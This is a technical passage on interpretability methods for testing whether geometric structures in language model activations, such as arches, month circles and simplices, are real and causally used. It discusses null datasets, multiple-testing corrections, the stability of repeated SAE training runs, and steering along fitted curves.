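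An orderly shape may also be irrelevant to the model's behaviour. In *Gradient descent finds parametric manifolds*, Ransome describes labelled probes that found an interpretable manifold in a language model, but interventions showed that it had no causal role in the task. A method that searched for directions by their effect on the model's output found a different subspace that did have a causal role.

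Labels don't help find concepts that nobody has thought to look for, such as scientific uncertainty, which Bhalla and colleagues found by searching without labels.

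## Testing a detected shape: null data, repeat runs and interventions

Without labels, researchers don't know in advance what a detected shape should look like, so they need other ways to test it. The analysis may have created the shape, or the search may have tried so many candidates that one looked good by chance. Even a shape that is really in the activations may have no effect on what the network does.

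### Arches from any smooth ordering

*Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (Diaconis, Goel and Holmes, 2008) analyses how 401 members of the US House of Representatives voted on 669 roll calls. It uses multidimensional scaling, which looks for coordinates that reproduce a table of distances. With straight-line distances, this method gives the same result as PCA. The members of each party fell along a horseshoe. Ecologists, archaeologists and psychologists had already seen such arches and usually attributed them to a hidden ordering, which here runs from the political left to the right.

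A simplified version of their model explains the arch. Members have positions from 0 to 1, and each bill divides them at a random point, with everyone on one side voting yes and everyone on the other voting no. Members at x and y disagree on a share |x − y| of the bills. If a yes counts as ½ and a no as −½, each disagreement adds 1 to the squared distance between two voting records, so the squared distance is proportional to |x − y|. On a straight line it would be proportional to (x − y)², so the records instead follow a curve, which changes direction at every bill.

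Let f(x) be the position of member x along a principal component. It has mean zero and satisfies

λf(x) = −½ ∫ |x − y| f(y) dy + constant

Differentiating twice gives λf″ = −f, and the slope of f is zero at both ends. The solutions are

fₖ(x) = cos(πkx), with λₖ = 1/(πk)²

The first component is half a cosine wave, cos πx, and the second is a full wave, cos 2πx. Since cos 2πx = 2 cos² πx − 1, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola, which is the arch. The first four components hold 61%, 15%, 7% and 4% of the variance, and a single left-to-right scale needs six components to reach 90%.

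Diaconis and colleagues used a transformed distance, 1 − exp(−d), because they trusted only the distances between similar members. This changes the waves slightly but still produces an arch. The order of members along the horseshoe mostly agreed with an outside rating of how liberal each member was, but the bend added no further information about their politics.

A random walk in a high-dimensional space produces the same waves, because its squared distances also grow in proportion to the number of steps. A random walk through 150 points needs about twelve components to capture 95% of the variance. The character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku needs six, so it is smoother. However, a smoother random path could also need six.

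Small differences in timing have a similar effect. In an example from *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, neuron i responds with strength aᵢ to a signal z(t), but with a small time shift τᵢ:

aᵢz(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t)

The second term adds a component shaped like the signal's slope, although there is only one signal. Shinn (2023) showed that PCA finds oscillations in smooth or shifted signals that do not oscillate. Dyer and Kording (2023) discuss this result in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best* and warn that very different datasets can share these oscillating components.

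One can test for this error by generating random curves whose average similarity at each separation matches that of the real data. These curves produce the same waves, so the waves are evidence only that similarity falls as separation grows.

### Circles that come from the training text

Similar mathematics may explain why language models have these shapes in the first place. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, began with word embedding models, which learn one vector per word from how often words occur near each other. For words i and j, the relevant quantity is approximately

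Mᵢⱼ = log(Pᵢⱼ/(PᵢPⱼ))

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability that the two words occur together and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their separate probabilities. The principal components of the embeddings are the eigenvectors of M, scaled by the square roots of the eigenvalues.

In Wikipedia, M for two months depends mainly on how many months apart they are. Call this dependence C(m), with C(m) = C(−m). For any frequency ω that fits a whole number of waves into the year,

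Σ C(m) cos(ω(i + m)) = cos(ωi) Σ C(m) cos(ωm), summed over m

because the sine terms cancel. The cosine is therefore an eigenvector, and so is the matching sine. Each such pair puts the months on a ring, and the slowest wave gives the familiar circle.

The theory also predicts waves that repeat more than once a year. Karkada and colleagues found that C falls off roughly exponentially with the time between two months. In that case, the variance of the ring that turns n times a year is proportional to 1/(1 + σ²π²n²), where σ measures how slowly C falls. The second ring then has at least half the radius of the first. Together the two rings form the closed curve with b = 2a, but with unequal radii. A cyclical concept would therefore normally have a span dimension of four or more, whether or not the network uses the extra dimensions. For sequences that do not wrap around, such as years, the theory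 predicts arches and waves from the same exponential formula that Diaconis and colleagues studied.

The circle does not depend on the months occurring together. When Karkada and colleagues deleted all the month–month entries from M, embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in a circle in the right order (they left out "May" because it is ambiguous). Other seasonal words carry the same information. For example, "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August". A few strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The proofs cover only word embeddings. For large language models, the evidence is that the predicted curves match the measured ones.

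The vectors really are arranged in a circle, so the circle is not an artefact of PCA. But the same circle appears in a word embedding model, which never has to work out what comes five months after November, so finding it in a language model is weak evidence that the model calculates with it. Without an intervention, we can't rule out that the circle is just a by-product of the training text. If moving a point around the circle changes the model's answers to match, as Engels and colleagues found, it makes sense to call the circle a representation, however it arose.

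### Simplices from random words

In high dimensions, points can form a simplex even when the data has no special structure. Five points form a simplex with five corners unless they all lie in the same flat three-dimensional space, which is very unlikely in thousands of dimensions.

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues used null data to criticise a prize-winning paper on Gemma 2B. That paper studied the vectors the model uses to score each possible next token. It found that categories of animals form simplices, and that the directions for a broad concept and a narrower one inside it are perpendicular in the way its theory predicts. Golechha and colleagues repeated the analysis with made-up categories, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". These categories also formed a simplex and passed the test for perpendicular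 directions. Animal categories gave the same two results when random vectors replaced the model's own.

This is partly because the cosine of the angle between two random vectors in d dimensions has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d, or 0.022 for Gemma 2B's 2,048 dimensions. The original paper also rescaled the vectors to have equal variance in every direction, which brings them closer to perpendicular. After this rescaling, words for joy were almost perpendicular to the direction for sadness, although one would expect them to point in opposite directions.

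The size of a simplex may be more informative than its existence. In a comment on *The geometry of feelings and nonsense*, a reader who ran the analysis on random tokens also got simplices, but their corners were closer to the centre than those of the animal categories. This would be expected if the members of a real category share a direction, because averaging preserves a shared direction, while the average of 100 unrelated vectors is only about a tenth as long as the vectors themselves.

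### What each kind of null data preserves

A null test is only as good as its match to the real data in every respect except the structure in question.

| Null data | What it preserves | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Every activation | The link between labels and positions |
| Random smooth curves | Average similarity at each separation | Any other pattern along the curve |
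| Gaussian cloud with matched covariance | The mean and the variance in every direction | Clusters, holes and curved shapes |
| Random groups of SAE atoms | The activity of each atom | Relations between the atoms in a real group |
| Untrained network | Architecture, tokens and text | Everything the network learned |

Shuffling the labels is a suitable test for claims that a shape follows a known concept, and Kantamneni and Tegmark used it to test the number helix. The test is too easy to pass when the labels have an order, because shuffling also destroys smoothness, so any quantity that drifts steadily through a text would pass.

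The Gaussian cloud has the same principal components and stable rank as the real data, so it cannot test a claim based on either. It is the natural comparison for persistent homology and clustering, but activations are sums of features that are usually absent, and such sums are rarely Gaussian. Passing this test may therefore show only that the activations are not Gaussian. A stricter test would shuffle each atom's weights across inputs, independently of the other atoms, and rebuild the activations. This shuffle, modeled on the time shifts in the grid-cell study, preserves how often and how strongly each atom is active but breaks the links between atoms.

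Random groups should match the real ones in size and in how often they are active, and Levinson's comparison was weak on this point. Random groups can also show that a test is uninformative. Levinson tested whether the model's next-token predictions differed more between corners of a simplex than within a corner. They did in all 13 candidate groups, by factors of 1.02 to 1.99, but also in the three null groups, by factors of 1.11 to 1.33.

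An untrained network gives similar activations to repeated occurrences of a word, so clusters of identical words will appear there too. A shape that is missing from the untrained network must depend on something learned, but it could still be a by-product of the text.

As in the lineup protocol, every null dataset has to go through the same search as the real data.

### A thousand clusters at once

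Suppose a search scores 1,000 clusters and compares each with its own null data at the 5% level. If none of the clusters contains a real shape, about 50 will pass anyway.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 1,000 clusters needs a p-value of at most 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005. With B null draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), which occurs when the real score exceeds every null score. Reaching 0.00005 takes 19,999 draws per cluster, or about 20 million in all. Damrich and colleagues needed 12 seconds to find the loops in 1,000 points and 78 minutes to find the voids. At those speeds, one computer would need more than seven years to run all the draws for loops and about 3,000 years for voids.

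There are cheaper options:

- Run the whole search on 19 complete null datasets and record the best score from each. If the data contains no real structure, the best real score has a 1 in 20 chance of beating all 19. This takes 19,000 computations, or about 63 hours for loops, but the scores must be comparable between clusters of different sizes.
- Use half the data to choose the 20 most promising clusters and the other half to test them. The threshold rises to 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which needs 399 draws per cluster.
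- Control the share of false discoveries instead of the chance of any. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values and accepts the first k if the k-th is at most 0.05k/1,000. If 20 clusters pass, their threshold is 0.001, which needs 999 draws per cluster. On average, up to 5% of the accepted clusters may then be false.

The count of tests should include every setting tried. For example, Levinson's two groupings of the atoms give 1,280 candidates before the number of corners is chosen.

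### Whether repeat runs find the same shape

SAE training starts from random values, so a shape that appears in only one run might be an accident of that run. Comparing individual atoms across runs is a poor way to check this. Bhalla and colleagues list unstable dictionaries among the known problems of SAEs, but argue that some of the instability is harmless because different sets of atoms can cover the same manifold equally well.

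A small example supports their point. Let one run represent a four-dimensional feature with atoms along the four coordinate axes, and let another run use

½(1, 1, 1, 1), ½(1, 1, −1, −1), ½(1, −1, 1, −1) and ½(1, −1, −1, 1)

These atoms are also perpendicular and span the same space, but the cosine between any atom of the first run and any atom of the second is 0.5 or −0.5. Someone who required a cosine of at least 0.7 to match atoms would conclude that the runs had nothing in common. The problem is milder when the atoms tile a ring. If each run has ten evenly spaced atoms, and one run's atoms fall halfway between the other's, the nearest atoms across runs have a cosine of 0.95. With four atoms per run, that cosine is 0.71.

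Comparing subspaces avoids this. For two groups of four perpendicular atoms, the average share of one group's squared length that lies in the other group's subspace is

¼ Σ (uᵢ·vⱼ)², summed over all i and j

where uᵢ and vⱼ are the atoms of the two groups. This is 1 in the example, since all sixteen squared cosines are 0.25. For random subspaces of a 768-dimensional space it averages 4/768, or about 0.5%. Different tilings are a good explanation for unstable atoms only if this share is high. The rebuilt points should also agree, because two shapes can occupy the same subspace.

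There is some evidence that the character-count curve recurs. Gurnee and colleagues found its features again in dictionaries of different sizes, although some features split according to the line width. Recurrence rules out an accident of one training run, but not a systematic artefact such as the arch that PCA produces every time it is applied to smoothly ordered data.

### Steering along a shape

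Interventions test whether a shape affects the model's output. Deleting the subspace that contains the shape tests whether the output depends on that subspace. The effect should be compared with that of deleting a random subspace of the same dimension, as Gurnee and colleagues did for the character count. They caution that other features may share the subspace, so deleting it can do damage unrelated to the shape. They consider this less likely for the character count because the count is active on so many tokens.

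Moving an activation along the shape is a more specific test. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B questions about days, months, letters and ages, such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the layer-28 activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve through the model's average output probabilities. Then they replaced the activation with 50 successive points between two answers, along either the first curve or a straight line.

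Along the curve, probability moved from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, which the researchers call teleportation. They scored each path by the average distance, −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ), between its outputs p and the nearest natural outputs q on the second curve.

They also tried the reverse, choosing a path along the curve of outputs and searching for activations that would produce it, without using the fitted activation curve in the search. The last column shows how closely these activations followed the fitted activation curve (R²), compared with a straight line.

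| Task | Distance from natural outputs: curve / straight line | Reverse test: optimised path / straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.34 / 0.93 | 0.77 / 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 / 1.09 | 0.75 / 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 / 6.95 | 0.78 / 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 / 13.49 | 0.47 / 0.24 |

Steering along the curve kept the outputs about 2.8 times closer to natural ones on average. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar contrast when a model's output should match a particular probability distribution.

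The straight line's failure is limited evidence for the fitted shape, because a straight line could fail whenever it leaves the data, whatever shape the data has. On an evenly spaced ring of weekdays, for example, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday lies only 22% of the radius from the center, where the model rarely or never has an activation. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models the harm from such unfamiliar activations without assuming any particular geometry.

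The curve may also succeed simply because it passes through the average activations for the days in between, and putting the Tuesday average into the model should produce "Tuesday". Seven separate clusters, visited in calendar order, would give much the same sequence. Useful controls would be straight segments joining the same averages and a smooth curve through them in the wrong order. Layer 28 is also close to the end of a 32-layer model, so activations there should resemble the outputs. The reverse test is stronger because it does not use the fitted curve, but its search covered only 32 principal components of the natural activations.

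*Curveball Steering* (2026) finds that steering along a curved path beats a straight one only in certain cases, and suggests first checking whether different regions of the activations need different steering directions. Wurgaft and colleagues' method also needs labels to compute the averages, and someone has to specify whether the order is cyclical. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version that needs neither labelled averages nor a specified order. It reached the intended answer on all four tasks of a similar benchmark, but its paths were more natural than those of other methods only when there were few possible answers.

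An intervention can fail even when the model uses the shape. In Mistral, the effect of intervening on the weekday ring fades from about layer 15, so someone who tried only layer 20 would have wrongly concluded that the model did not use the ring.

Wurgaft and colleagues also steered through shapes with an intrinsic dimension of two. They gave the model long sequences of words from a random walk on a 5 × 5 grid, until its activations formed a sheet laid out like the grid. Moving along one coordinate of the sheet changed the predicted row and left the column almost unchanged. The same experiment on a filled simplex with five corners would have to control four coordinates. A more useful test there would move the activation to a point with weights of, for example, 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 0%, and check whether the model's predictions mix those of the five corners in the same proportions. Comparing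 curved with straight paths would not help, because every straight path between two points of the simplex stays inside it.
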